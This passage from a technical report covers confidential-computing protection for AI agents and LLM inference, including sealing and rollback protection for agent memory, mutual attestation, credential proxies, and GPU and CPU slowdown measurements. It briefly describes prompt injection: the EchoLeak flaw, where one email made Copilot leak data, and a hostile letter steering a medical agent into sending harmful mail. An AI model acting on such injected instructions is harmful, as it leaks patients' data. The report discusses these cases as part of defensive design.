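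Van Lare also claims that a diverted connection would fail because the impostor could not pass attestation. This is true if the impostor is an ordinary machine, but in the attack that Sardar, Moustafa and Aura describe, it is a genuine TEE with the approved software, so it would pass and receive the secret. To prevent this, the key service would also have to check whose machine it is.

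## What happens to an agent's memory between model calls?

An agent's memory lasts longer than the program that created it. Attestation and memory encryption protect data while a TEE is running, but an agent that works for a week also has to save notes, restart after updates and crashes, move between machines and send data to tools. Each time, data leaves the protected memory and needs some other protection.

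Forough and colleagues also write that fixed code decides what an ordinary cloud service does with its data, whereas an agent's model chooses the next action partly from the text it has just read. They add that an agent's permissions often exist only as sentences in its prompt. Mishra (2026), a product manager at the vendor Nutanix, says in the talk *Running AI Agents Inside TEEs Without Losing Your Mind* that agents also call tools that were not included in the measurement taken when the machine started.

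### A week of medical correspondence

Suppose a medical practice rents cloud machines for an agent that answers letters from patients and hospitals. It has five parts:

- The orchestrator builds the prompts, calls the model and carries out the actions the model chooses.
- The model server runs the language model on a confidential GPU.
- The vector database finds relevant passages in patients' records.
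- The mail tool logs in to the practice's mail account and sends messages.
- The saved notes, a file on the operator's disk, hold what the agent needs to remember from one day to the next.

The first four run in separate confidential virtual machines, and the practice keeps a key service in its own office. On Monday a patient asks for her test results and says her husband may have a copy. The agent saves this permission in its notes.

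| Item of memory | Where it is plaintext | Key that protects it elsewhere | Component that could leak it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, prompts and tool results | In the CPUs running the orchestrator and model server, and in GPU memory | Each virtual machine's memory key, and TLS keys between machines | The orchestrator, for example by copying a prompt into a log |
| KV cache | In GPU memory | The GPU session keys and the virtual machine's memory key, if the server moves it to the CPU side | The model server, if it mixes up two patients' caches |
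| Records and their vectors | In the database's CPU during a search | The database's memory key and disk key | The vector database, if it answers anyone who asks |
| Saved notes | In the orchestrator's CPU while it uses them | A storage key from the practice's key service | The orchestrator, including any old version that can still get the key |
| Mail token | In the mail tool's CPU | The mail tool's memory key, and a storage key on disk | The mail tool, or the orchestrator if the token gets into a prompt |
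| Sent messages | At the recipient's mail provider | TLS keys, but only on the way there | The mail provider or the recipient |
| Logs, traces and crash dumps | Wherever the software writes them | None, unless the practice adds one | Logging and monitoring tools |

The vector database needs as much protection as the records. It stores each passage with a vector, a list of numbers that represents the passage's meaning, and answers a query by finding the closest vectors. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) points out that this search needs the vectors in plaintext, and that researchers showed in 2023 how to turn a vector back into most of the passage. An operator who copies only the vectors can recover much of the patients' records.

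If the practice can't run the database in a TEE, it could encrypt the vectors in a form that can still be searched. *Efficient Privacy-Preserving Retrieval Augmented Generation with Distance-Preserving Encryption* (Ye, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes a scheme that preserves only the order of distances between a query and the stored vectors. The database can then rank the passages without revealing to its operator how close they are to each other, though the operator can still see which ones match each query.

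Few researchers have studied running the whole search process inside TEEs. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, lists doing so efficiently as future work. Forough and colleagues found no system in which several users share a TEE-protected vector store and every search includes an attestation check.

### Sealing the notes

Sealing means encrypting saved data with a key that only particular software can get. Intel SGX derives this key inside the processor:

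K = KDF(chip secret, program identity)

A key derivation function (KDF) turns its inputs into a key. The program doesn't have to store the key, because the processor can derive it again after a restart. But as *Migrating SGX Enclaves with Persistent State* (2018) explains, data sealed this way can be decrypted only on the machine that sealed it. If the operator moved the agent to another server, the agent would lose access to its notes.

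A confidential virtual machine can get its key from outside instead. *CVM-Store* (Sommer, Misono and colleagues, 2026), a storage system from the Technical University of Munich, uses the same basic procedure used to release model weights. A key service sends the storage key only to a virtual machine that passes attestation. The virtual machine can get the key on any approved machine, so the agent can still read its notes after Tuesday's move.

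On Thursday the developer fixes a bug in the orchestrator, which changes its measurement. Whether the new version can read the old notes depends on how the practice sealed them:

- If the key depends on the exact measurement, the new version gets a different key. *TEE-based Key-Value Stores* (2025) warns that any change affecting the measurement makes the old data undecipherable.
- If the key depends on the developer's signature, the new version can open the notes. So can every other program with that signature, including last year's version with a known flaw.
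- The old version can check the new one and hand over the data. A design in *On Securing the Software Development Lifecycle in IoT RISC-V Trusted Execution Environments* (2026) permits this only if the new version has a higher version number. It derives the transfer key from both programs' identities and the current session, so an interrupted transfer can't later resume with outdated notes.
- With a key service, the practice adds the new measurement to the policy, waits for the new version to open the notes, and removes the old measurement.

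A handover requires the old version to be running and trustworthy. If the practice has just revoked it because of a serious flaw, there may be nothing left to perform the transfer. *Building secure distributed applications the DECENT way* (2020) suggests preparing for this by sealing the data under a key that a designated recovery program can also obtain.

The key service is the most practical choice for the medical agent but, as with model weights, anyone who can change the service's policy can access the notes. The survey *SoK* (2022) reports that some TEEs tie sealed data to a firmware version, so the practice also has to watch for firmware updates.

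### Restoring an old copy

On Wednesday the patient withdraws her permission to share results with her husband, and the agent updates its notes. That night the operator crashes the virtual machine, restores Tuesday's copy of the disk and restarts the agent. The old notes still decrypt because the key hasn't changed, so the agent reads the old permission and sends the husband the results.

Sealing doesn't prevent a rollback, in which an attacker restores an older copy of the disk. A running program can detect the change by keeping a hash of its files in protected memory, but a crash erases that hash. *Rollbaccine* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) points out that the restarted program can't distinguish a rollback from an ordinary crash. In the paper's example, an attacker repeatedly restores the disk to reset a limit on password guesses. The same attack could reset an agent's daily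 limit on outgoing messages.

The usual defence is a monotonic counter, which can only go up. Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues (2025), in *It's a Feature, Not a Bug*, describe how earlier systems use one:

1. The program hashes each saved file, then hashes those hashes together to get a single value, D.
2. It combines D with the current counter value c and signs H(D ‖ c). This signature is the seal.
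3. Every later update increases the counter and produces a new seal.
4. After a restart, the program checks the signature, compares c with the counter, and checks the files against D.

If Tuesday's notes are numbered 41 and Wednesday's are numbered 42, the counter is at 42 by Wednesday. A restored copy of Tuesday's notes still has a valid signature for 41, but the agent rejects it because the number doesn't match the counter.

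The operator must not control the counter. Early SGX processors provided trusted counters, but Intel TDX and AMD SEV do not. Sommer and colleagues report that using SGX's counters for a confidential virtual machine adds 60 to 250 milliseconds per update, and that the counters wear out within days. Their own system groups writes into batches called epochs, which an outside counter service confirms every 1 to 281 milliseconds, depending on the settings.

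After a crash, an attacker can restore the disk only to the last confirmed epoch. The medical agent could still lose a change it made just before the crash, so it should wait for confirmation before acting on a withdrawn permission or sending a letter.

On AMD SEV-SNP, CVM-Store came within about 1% of the drive's raw speed when writing large objects, such as model weights, and within 1–19% when reading them. An agent's notes are mostly small, so these results are little help in predicting how fast CVM-Store could save them.

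A counter detects an old copy of the agent's notes but can't recover the new one, so the operator can still destroy the notes and stop the agent. *Rollbaccine* keeps copies of disk writes on other machines so that the program can recover. This reduced performance by no more than 19% in most tests, but a benchmark modelled on a mail server lost 71% of its throughput and its latency rose 2.7-fold. The benchmark frequently forces data to disk and has to wait for the copies each time. An agent that saves after every message might have the same problem.

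Sometimes the practice needs to restore an old copy, for instance if Thursday's update corrupts the notes. A plain counter would reject Wednesday's good copy as an attack. Burke and colleagues built Rebound, which allows a rollback if an authorised person requests it and records the request and the reason in a tamper-evident log. Rebound also includes the version history in the latest seal. Otherwise an attacker could show the administrator an old list of backups, with its old but valid seal, and trick them into choosing a vulnerable version.

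Rebound lengthened simple software builds by less than a second and complex ones by less than 5%. The tests covered software releases, not agent memory. An authorised rollback can also erase an agent's record of letters it has already sent, so the agent may send them again, and storage software can't solve this problem.

### Attestation between components

The orchestrator has to check the model server before sending it a patient's letter. The vector database also has to check each program that sends it a request, because otherwise the operator can write a program to request every record.

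Mutual attestation requires each side to give the other fresh evidence of its hardware and software. RA-TLS allows this because either the client or the server can check the other's certificate during the handshake, as *PRA-TLS* (2026) notes. The diversion and relay attacks on attested TLS also threaten these internal connections.

Each component needs a list of the measurements it accepts, but the list can't be part of its code. If the orchestrator's code contained the database's hash and the database's code contained the orchestrator's, each hash would depend on the other and nobody could calculate either. The practice therefore has to supply the list separately, and the evidence should cover both the list and the code. The software kit in the 2020 *DECENT* paper also makes the sealing key depend on the list, so an operator can't substitute a more permissive list and still open the old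 data.

Components may also run on different makers' chips. *AI Identity* (2026) describes CrossGuard, a protocol that lets TEEs on Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP attest to each other and keeps the records on a blockchain. *InterSAGE* (2026) proposes that after two agents have checked each other, their session should permit only the actions that both agents' own limits allow. If the practice's agent may read records and send mail, and a hospital's agent may read records and book appointments, the session permits only reading records.

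These checks don't show that an action matches the patient's request. A request for one test result may become a request for her whole file after passing through two agents and a tool. Forough and colleagues found no standard way to prove that the final action stays within the original request, even when every component has attested correctly.

### Keeping the mail token away from the model

The simplest way to let an agent send mail is to put the password in its prompt or settings. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes the result at a healthcare company, where an audit found credentials scattered across start-up scripts, workspace files and configuration files that any user of the machine could read.

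The company moved the credentials into a proxy, a separate program beside each agent. The agent sends requests without credentials to the proxy, which checks their destination, size and rate, adds the credentials and forwards the requests. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) recommends the same separation, because nobody can rely on a language model to keep a secret. It reports a test of one product, Corvic Security Vault, in which an agent used outside services without ever holding a reusable credential. The researchers ran the test in their own account, with services they had set up themselves.

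A proxy hides the token from the agent, but the operator can still read it unless the proxy runs in a TEE. In the medical example, the mail tool is the proxy. It gets the token from the key service after attestation, and the orchestrator sends it only a recipient and a message.

If a malicious letter misleads the model, the agent can still ask the mail tool to send something harmful. Forough and colleagues cite a commercial example, EchoLeak, a 2025 flaw in Microsoft's Copilot through which a single email could make it leak data without any action by the user. The mail tool should therefore also restrict recipients, and perhaps require staff approval for any new address.

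### Calls to outside services

The mail tool encrypts each letter with TLS, but the receiving mail server decrypts it. From then on, the letter's confidentiality depends on that server's security and its owner's honesty. The same applies to data sent to a booking system, a search engine or a translation service.

When an agent uses an outside model, the model provider receives the whole prompt. Many agents reach their provider through an API router, a service that forwards requests to several providers. The router decrypts everything that passes through it, so a dishonest one can steal credentials or change the commands that the model sends back.

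Xie, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Proxy Knows Too Much*, propose AEGIS, which moves the router's forwarding code into a TEE. A small client-side program checks the router's attestation before releasing the prompt. AEGIS blocked all four kinds of attack they tested and added about six milliseconds per request. The trusted forwarding code is 851 lines long, so an outsider could realistically read it. But the provider still receives plaintext, and the router's owner still sees the length and timing of messages and the number of tokens.

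These details can be sensitive on their own. If the medical agent contacts a cancer clinic's booking system soon after a letter arrives, an observer may guess the diagnosis without decrypting anything.

### Logs, traces and crash dumps

An agent's behaviour is hard to predict, so developers need a record, or trace, of what it did. A trace typically contains every prompt, tool call and result, and many companies send traces to a separate monitoring service. If the practice sends its traces without encrypting them first, the practice itself is copying the patients' letters out of the TEE.

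A crash dump is a copy of a program's memory, saved so developers can find out why it failed. It can contain letters, tokens, keys and leftover copies of old prompts like those Ibrahim and colleagues found in llama.cpp. Developers can turn dumps off, or encrypt them with a key only the practice holds. For routine monitoring, a TEE can release much less. The one in AEGIS reports token counts, status and response times to its host, but no prompts or replies.

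Administrators may have an even easier way into a confidential virtual machine. Many companies manage their servers with Kubernetes, which starts programs across a group of machines. Its command `kubectl exec` opens a session inside a running container, and Schambach, Arnautov and colleagues (2026) warn in *ENCLAVEX* that an administrator can use it to enter the virtual machine. Memory encryption doesn't help, because the administrator's commands run inside the machine it protects.

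EnclaveX gives secrets to an attested application rather than to the whole virtual machine. It first attests the virtual machine and an NVIDIA GPU to a service that runs in its own TEE. That service gives a signing key to a module in the virtual machine's operating system. The module measures the AI application and signs the measurement, and the service releases the decryption keys only if the application matches the owner's policy. EnclaveX also disables memory dumps inside the virtual machine. Its attestation service is meant to admit only one copy of each virtual machine, which would stop an operator from running two medical agents from the same notes.

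Schambach and colleagues tested EnclaveX with an 8-billion-parameter model on an NVIDIA H200. They measured no slowdown compared with an ordinary confidential virtual machine, and the application check added about 15 milliseconds to an attestation of 1.16 seconds. But they used a pre-production Intel system and had to skip part of the verification. They also don't report trying to break in as an administrator. EnclaveX doesn't encrypt the application's memory separately from the rest of the virtual machine, so an administrator who found a flaw in the machine's operating system might still be able to read that memory. Two of the four researchers work at Scontain, which develops the SCONE software used in EnclaveX.

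### Research systems for whole agents

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) presents Omega, one of the most complete designs so far. Omega runs many agents and the model server in one confidential virtual machine with an NVIDIA H100. AMD's processors allow several privilege levels inside a virtual machine, and Omega uses three. A small monitor has the highest level, the orchestrator and storage software have the next, and the agents and model server have the lowest. Omega keeps long-term memory in an encrypted log and uses a trusted counter to detect old copies.

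The orchestrator checks every message to a tool or another agent against written rules, which the agents can't change. For example, a rule could let the medical agent send mail only to approved addresses, and no more than once per letter. Omega also signs evidence that covers the agent, the model, the rules and the result. The first full check takes 8.3 seconds for the platform, 15.6 for the model and 1.6 for the agent. Omega can then reuse these results, so covering each new input and output takes about 0.2 seconds.

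On a set of web tasks, Omega took 5–20% less time per step than a design with a separate confidential virtual machine for each agent. It was 7% slower on average than ordinary virtual machines and 36% slower than containers, a lighter way of separating programs. However, the prototype didn't include the privilege levels or the trusted start-up process. The researchers estimated that the levels would add at most 0.03% to the running time, but they haven't tested whether the finished design would keep a hostile agent away from the others.

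*AgenTEE* (Abdollahi, Al Sadi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for phones and other personal devices that uses Arm's Confidential Compute Architecture to put the agent, the model and third-party apps in separate virtual machines that attest to each other. The virtual machines exchange data through shared memory that the device's operating system can't read. Running the parts this way took less than 5.15% longer than running them as ordinary processes. No commercial hardware with this Arm feature was available, so the researchers used a prototype on a small development board. AgenTEE mainly protects companies' models and code. The user's requests still pass through the ordinary operating system, which can read them.

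*Proof-of-Guardrail in AI Agents and What (Not) to Trust from It* (2026) describes a narrower use of a TEE, in which a developer runs a private agent inside a publicly known safety filter and the TEE signs a hash of each question and answer. Without seeing the agent's code, users can confirm that the filter ran, but not that it caught every harmful answer.

The evidence is weakest for persistent agent memory. Forough and colleagues judge its protection to be much less mature than that of single model calls. The longest tasks in Omega's tests took 31 steps, and CVM-Store's published speeds are for storage, not for a working agent. A practice that wanted to run the medical agent for a week would have to combine sealing, counters, attestation and tool restrictions largely by itself.

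## How much slower is inference on a single processor?

On a single GPU, confidential computing (CC) can reduce a language model's speed by less than 1% or by nearly 40%, depending mostly on the software. The GPU's arithmetic hardly slows down. Phala's *TEE is Really Fast on Nvidia Blackwell* (2026) reports that a B300, one of NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs, multiplies matrices at 99.8% of its normal speed with CC mode on. Phala sells confidential AI services, but the result is plausible because the GPU's cores work as usual once the data has reached them.

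The delays come from the link between the CPU and GPU. The CPU starts each piece of work on the GPU, and the commands and data sent over the link must be encrypted. The overhead therefore depends on how often a program uses the link and how much arithmetic the GPU does in between.

### Three measures of speed

A language model answers in two phases. During prefill it processes the whole prompt at once, which keeps the GPU busy with a large amount of arithmetic. During decode it generates the reply one token at a time. Researchers measure the speed in three ways:

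- **Time to first token** is the delay between a request's arrival and the first token of the reply. It consists mostly of prefill and any time the request spends in a queue.
- **Time per output token** is the average gap between the tokens after that. Some researchers call it inter-token latency.
- **Throughput** is the number of tokens the server generates per second for all its users together.

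A server usually handles several requests as a batch and generates one token for each of them in every decode step. During decode, then,

throughput = batch size ÷ time per step

The same slowdown can produce quite different percentages. If a step takes 15 milliseconds instead of 10, the time per token and the cost per token on a rented machine both rise by 50%, but throughput falls by 33%. Some researchers divide the lost throughput by the lower throughput, which makes the loss look larger. The throughput losses below are all relative to the same set-up with confidential computing off.

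### What it costs to start work on the GPU

In August 2026, Asad and Grunseid published the most detailed study of the causes, with Daniyal Khan as first author. They ran each test twice on the same server, which had Intel Xeon CPUs and NVIDIA B200 GPUs, using the same disks and model files. Only the GPU's CC mode and the virtual machine's TDX protection changed between runs.

They also restarted the machine before each run, because earlier programs could leave the GPU in a bad state. One early test without a restart showed 16% overhead for a workload whose real overhead was 2%. Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai, so they have an interest in reporting low overhead, though they also published their high results. They did not measure attestation or the time a confidential virtual machine takes to start.

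A GPU runs a model as a long series of kernels, small programs that each do one job, such as a matrix multiplication. The CPU normally submits them one by one. In Asad and Grunseid's tests, each submission took 3.45 microseconds with confidential computing off and 15.7 with it on. They attribute the extra 12 microseconds to the encrypted command channel between the driver and the GPU. Waiting for the GPU to finish took about 1.6 microseconds either way.

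This gives a simple model of the overhead:

extra time per step = number of submissions × 12 microseconds

Asad and Grunseid tested it with Qwen3.5-9B, a 9-billion-parameter model, on vLLM, a widely used program for serving language models. The batch size was 8.

1. With confidential computing off, the server generated 1,772 tokens per second. A step produces 8 tokens, so it took 8 ÷ 1,772 seconds, or 4.51 milliseconds.
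2. vLLM makes about 185 submissions per step. At 12 microseconds each, they should add about 2.2 milliseconds.
3. With confidential computing on, the server generated 1,179 tokens per second, or one step every 6.79 milliseconds. The measured increase was 2.28 milliseconds, close to the prediction.

Throughput fell by a third, but the encryption calculations took up only 0.5% of the CPU's time, so a faster cipher would hardly help. Larger batches would reduce the slowdown, because the 2.28 milliseconds added to each step stay roughly the same while the step does more work. Asad and Grunseid project that the increase in step time would shrink from 50% to about 15% at the batch sizes that busy services use.

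The 12-microsecond figure is less firm than the close match suggests. In another of their tests, an artificial program with 181 submissions per step slowed down by 3.7 milliseconds, or about 20 microseconds per submission. They describe 12 microseconds as a minimum and measured more when several GPUs worked together.

In *How does NVIDIA Confidential Computing impact inference and training performance?*, Verma and Drean (2026) of Tinfoil, another vendor, also found a larger increase in kernel launch time. On a B300, launching a kernel took 26 microseconds with confidential computing on, 3.5 times as long as the 7.4 microseconds it took with it off. On Hopper, it took only about twice as long.

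### Replacing hundreds of commands with one

A program can reduce the delay from sending commands to the GPU by sending fewer of them. NVIDIA's CUDA graphs already allow this. The program records a fixed sequence of kernels once, and the CPU then starts the whole sequence with a single command. Developers used CUDA graphs before confidential GPUs existed, because submitting commands takes some time on any GPU.

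In Asad and Grunseid's artificial program, confidential computing lengthened a step from 2.64 to 6.36 milliseconds in eager mode, where the CPU submits every kernel separately. With the whole step in one graph, the time rose only from 2.50 to 2.59 milliseconds, or about 4%.

Real serving programs rarely put a whole step into one graph. vLLM splits its graph at every attention layer, the part of the model that reads the KV cache, so it still needed about 185 submissions. The slowdown was much larger in eager mode, where confidential computing cut vLLM's throughput from 246 to 127 tokens per second. Verma and Drean found that switching vLLM to eager mode added 25 to 35 percentage points to the decode overhead. Most users can leave graphs on, but some tools for studying a model's internal workings require eager mode.

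CUDA graphs can also speed up prefill. In a test with 16 simultaneous requests, they cut the time to first token from 1,114 to 380 milliseconds with confidential computing on, and from 1,058 to 355 milliseconds with it off. Because the improvement is almost the same either way, CUDA graphs are worth using on any server but don't reduce the relative slowdown from confidential computing.

### A tiny copy that makes the GPU wait

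CUDA graphs don't remove all of the overhead, because the CPU must also read back the GPU's results. Each decode step produces a token for every request. The scheduler, which decides what the serving program runs next, must check those tokens to determine which replies have finished.

The tokens amount to very little data. On an ordinary machine, the scheduler requests a copy and prepares the next step while the hardware delivers it. In CC mode, the data passes through the encrypted bounce buffer, and the copy function doesn't return until the copy is complete. The scheduler has to wait, so it starts the next step late and the GPU sits idle.

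Asad and Grunseid measured the effect on SGLang, another popular serving program, with the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B. The standard version lost 34% of its throughput with 16 or 32 simultaneous requests and 39% with 64. Unlike the overhead of submissions, this loss didn't shrink as the number of requests grew. With 64 requests, the time per output token rose by 51% and the time to first token by 58%. The GPU was busy 57% of the time instead of 74% and drew 543 watts instead of 687.

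They found that confidential computing reduced the throughput of Nemotron-3-Super-120B by only 1.7–2.8%, a much smaller loss, even with the same standard version of SGLang. This model's design requires SGLang to finish one step before preparing the next, with or without confidential computing, so confidential computing did not remove any overlap between steps.

Phala found the same problem in vLLM, measuring throughput losses of 13–27% on Blackwell systems. By default, vLLM prepares the next step while it collects the last step's output. Phala reports that this shortens each step by about 3 milliseconds on an ordinary machine but lengthens it by about 4 milliseconds in CC mode. Turning the feature off recovered 57% of the lost performance. *The Serialized Bridge* (2026), Phala's full paper, also describes a smaller test on a Hopper H200, where confidential computing cancelled the feature's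 benefit but didn't make it cause a comparable slowdown.

The vendors disagree about how long a small copy takes. Phala puts the fixed delay in sending data to the GPU at about 330 microseconds per copy. Asad and Grunseid's transfer rates imply about 31 microseconds for a whole 4 KB copy. They used different software and GPUs, but neither explains a tenfold difference.

### The software patches

A worker thread, a part of the program that can run alongside the scheduler, can handle the copy instead. The copy takes as long as before, but the scheduler no longer waits for it. Phala recovered up to 92% of the lost performance this way when the server was busy, though it measured this in only one set of tests.

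Asad and Grunseid tested a patched version of SGLang with Qwen2.5-72B, compressed to fit on one B200. With 1 to 32 simultaneous requests, the difference in throughput ranged from a loss of 0.6% to a gain of 0.2%, which is within the normal variation between runs. Across ten combinations of prompt and reply length, the median loss was 1.2% and the worst was 6.5%, for prompts of 4,096 tokens and replies of 1,024.

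Asad and Grunseid present this as removing the 34–39% loss, but the two results come from different models. The patched server ran a model with nine times as many parameters, so each step probably took longer and a fixed delay would have mattered less even without the patch. They also report that the worker thread cut the time per output token on one GPU from 8.68 to 5.63 milliseconds, matching an ordinary machine, but they don't say which model this was. The patch clearly helps a lot, but it is less certain how close it would bring a small, fast model to normal speed.

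Their patched software included two other changes. The first was to time kernels with a different clock on the GPU. Serving programs often time several versions of a kernel and keep the fastest, but NVIDIA restricts the usual timers in CC mode because precise timings could reveal secrets. The restricted timers can even return negative numbers, which may lead the program to choose a slow kernel. The second change was to stop the program from requesting pinned memory. This kind of host memory normally speeds up copies because the GPU can read it directly, but it gave no benefit in CC mode on their system.

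NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won’t Slow You Down* (2026) lists the worker thread, the new clock and CUDA graphs for prefill in SGLang among the company's own improvements. Asad and Grunseid wrote that the worker thread was not yet standard in the released serving programs at the time of their study. A customer who installs an ordinary release may therefore get the slow version without realising it.

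In Verma and Drean's Blackwell tests, some of which used several GPUs, the slowdown also depended heavily on the serving program. Confidential computing increased the time between tokens by as little as 1% with programs that NVIDIA had adapted. With unmodified vLLM, the increase was about 30% on busy servers and more than 100% with few simultaneous requests.

Confidential computing takes up little GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid found that it reserves a fixed 700 MB on a B200, which has 183 GB available. For the 70-billion-parameter Llama model described earlier, 700 MB would hold the KV cache for about 2,100 tokens.

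### Why results on older GPUs differ

Results on NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs, the H100 and H200, vary almost as widely. The first of these studies, *Confidential Computing on NVIDIA Hopper GPUs* (Zhu, Yin and colleagues, 2024), reported average throughput losses below 9%, and almost none for the largest model tested. Three of the five researchers worked at Phala, and the work was funded by io.net and the IOG Foundation, which both have an interest in decentralised computing.

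Their figures fit the idea of a fixed delay per step. On an H100 serving one request at a time, Llama 3.1 8B took 7.56 milliseconds per token normally and 8.11 with confidential computing. The larger Phi-3 14B took 14.33 and 15.02 milliseconds. The increases, 0.56 and 0.69 milliseconds, are similar, but the loss of throughput falls from 6.8% to 4.6% because the larger model takes longer per token.

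The result for the largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, is weak evidence that the overhead is small, because the model ran so slowly. Zhu and colleagues compressed it to 4 bits per weight to fit it on one GPU, and it generated only 2.5 tokens per second, or one every 400 milliseconds. At that speed, an extra half millisecond per token would be too small to notice. The compressed weights take up about 35 GB, which this H100 can read from memory in about 9 milliseconds, so a well-tuned version should run many times faster. The same fixed delay would then be a noticeable share of the time per token.

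Chrapek and colleagues at ETH Zurich measured losses of 4.4–7.5% with Llama 2 7B on an H100 in 2025. The loss shrank with larger batches and longer prompts. They rented separate confidential and ordinary machines from Azure, so small differences between them may have affected the result.

*Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX*, by Wang, Waqas and Smith (2026) of Mozilla-owned Anonym, reports larger losses on Google's cloud. In one test, they kept the number of simultaneous requests fixed by sending a new one whenever another finished. Mistral 7B lost 11–16% of its throughput. Qwen3-30B-A3B reached a maximum of 0.84 requests per second on the confidential machine, with 32 simultaneous requests, compared with 1.01 on the ordinary machine, with about 40.

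Near that limit, a modest loss of capacity can cause a very long wait. With 32 requests, the median time to first token for Qwen3 was 2.9 seconds on the ordinary machine and 20.8 seconds on the confidential one. Wang and colleagues recommend reserving 15–25% more capacity as a starting point and then testing with real traffic.

Wang and colleagues also report that confidential computing raised the average time to first token by 22% for Mistral and 28% for Qwen3 when requests arrived at a fixed rate. These figures are weak evidence of the delay on a service that isn't overloaded. Mistral was sent 10 requests per second, although it had managed at most 1.54 in the other test, and the first token took 280 seconds on average even without confidential computing. Requests probably spent most of that time in a queue. Wang and colleagues didn't investigate what caused the overhead or name the serving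 program, so it is unclear why their losses exceed those at ETH Zurich.

Schambach and colleagues measured the largest Hopper losses when they tested EnclaveX on an H200. EnclaveX itself added no overhead, but the confidential virtual machine and GPU were much slower than ordinary ones. With Llama 3.1 8B, the time between tokens rose by 74% for a single request and by 35% for a batch of 64. They report throughput overheads of 63% and 35%, which agree with those times only if they divided the difference in throughput by the lower throughput. In that case, throughput was about 39% lower than on an ordinary machine for a single request and 26% lower for the batch.

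This is far more than Zhu and colleagues found with the same model and GPU type, but the software was different. Schambach and colleagues stored each weight in 8 bits instead of 16 and used an early 2025 version of TensorRT-LLM, NVIDIA's own serving software. An H200 can read 8 GB of weights in about 1.7 milliseconds, so a step can be short enough that a delay of 1.2 milliseconds would lengthen it by about 70%. Faster software therefore increases the percentage slowdown from confidential computing, unless its developers also make it use the CPU–GPU link less often.

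| Study | GPU | Model and software | Simultaneous requests | Throughput lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 1 | 6.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B, vLLM | 1 | 8.8% |
| Zhu and colleagues | H100 | Llama 3.1 70B at 4 bits, vLLM | 1 | None measurable |
| Chrapek and colleagues | H100 | Llama 2 7B, vLLM | Various batch sizes | 4.4–7.5% |
| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Mistral 7B, software not named | Up to 100 | 11–16% |
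| Wang and colleagues | H100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B, software not named | 40–50 | 17% |
| Schambach and colleagues | H200 | Llama 3.1 8B at 8 bits, TensorRT-LLM | 1–64 | 39% falling to 26% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3.5-9B, vLLM | 8 | 33% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen3-8B, standard SGLang | 16–64 | 34–39% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Nemotron 120B, standard SGLang | 16–64 | 1.7–2.8% |
| Asad and Grunseid | B200 | Qwen2.5-72B, patched SGLang | 1–32 | Under 1% |

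All of these tests kept one model on the GPU. A service that switches between models has to send the weights over the encrypted link at each switch. Martínez Ibarra, Stephen and colleagues (2025), in *Performance of Confidential Computing GPUs*, tested this on an H100 and found that throughput was 45–70% higher without confidential computing, which means that using it reduced throughput by 31–41%.

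An agent that serves one employee can easily fall at the slower end of this range. It sends one request at a time, often to a small model, so the fixed overhead takes up a larger share of the total time. The company with the invoice agent should therefore test its own model and serving program with the number of requests it expects.

### Running the model on a CPU instead

A company can avoid the CPU–GPU link by running a small model on a confidential CPU. A major cause of overhead is then decrypting the weights and KV cache as the processor reads them from main memory.

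Chrapek and colleagues measured the slowdown on Intel servers with Llama 2 7B, using 1,024-token prompts and 128-token replies. For SGX, they ran the whole serving program inside an enclave. They compared each setup with the same server running the program directly, without a virtual machine.

| Set-up | Overhead |
|---|---|
| Ordinary virtual machine, one processor | 1.8–5.4% |
| SGX enclave, one processor | 4.8–6.2% |
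| TDX virtual machine, one processor | 5.5–10.7% |
| TDX virtual machine, two processors | 12.1–23.8% |
| SGX enclave, two processors | Up to 230% |

The ranges cover both throughput and the time per token. Part of TDX's overhead comes from using a virtual machine, which SGX doesn't require. TDX added 3.0–7.0% overhead compared with an ordinary virtual machine. It also didn't apply a setting for large memory pages, which reduce the work of translating addresses. This slowed inference by up to 5% in the tests with two processors.

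Two processors did much worse because all data passing between them needs encryption, and because TDX and SGX handled memory placement badly. A program runs fastest when each processor uses the memory attached to it. SGX presents all the memory as a single pool, so a processor may have to fetch its data from the other processor's memory. TDX did not follow the researchers' instructions about where to put the data. Llama 2 70B needed both processors' memory, and it took more than 200 milliseconds to generate each word, which the researchers treated as normal reading speed.

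Larger batches reduced the overhead on one processor, as on a GPU. With 16-bit weights, the overhead fell from 7–10% to 4–7% once the processor had reached its maximum throughput. Longer prompts also reduced it, but only up to about 2,048 tokens. Beyond that, the KV cache no longer fitted well in the processor's caches, so the processor had to fetch and decrypt more of it from main memory.

These results depend on AMX, a set of circuits for matrix multiplication in Intel's recent server processors. With large batches, the same software ran several times slower without AMX, and TDX's overhead was also higher.

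Chrapek and colleagues also ran document retrieval inside TDX, including the database, and measured a slowdown of 6–7%. They tested keyword search, keyword search with a second ranking step, and vector search. An agent that looks up contracts or patients' records could therefore run the search on a confidential CPU with a moderate slowdown, even if the model needs a GPU.

### The cost in money

A confidential GPU generates text much faster than a confidential CPU, but it costs much more to rent. Chrapek and colleagues calculated the cost of a million tokens from Llama 2 7B, using Google's discounted "spot" prices for CPUs. For small batches with short prompts, the confidential H100 cost up to twice as much per token as the CPU with TDX. The difference shrank as the batch grew, and at a batch size of 128 the costs were about equal.

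Prompt length mattered even more. In a test with a batch size of 4, doubling the prompt length took the GPU from 86% more expensive than the CPU to 10% cheaper.

Spot prices change often, and Intel supplied hardware for the study. Llama 2 7B is a small model by current standards. A confidential CPU may still be cheaper for an agent that handles occasional short requests with a model of that size. The GPU is better suited to long documents and many simultaneous users, and agents tend to accumulate long contexts as they work.

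## What does it cost across several GPUs, in training and in loading?

When a model runs on several GPUs, encryption adds overhead to the data the GPUs send each other as well as to the link with the CPU. Asad and Grunseid measured this on a server with eight B200s, whose NVLink connections encrypt traffic in hardware. A well-configured model running on all eight GPUs lost about 3% of its throughput. Training slowed by 11–24%, and copies between CPU and GPU took at least five times as long.

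### How several GPUs share one model

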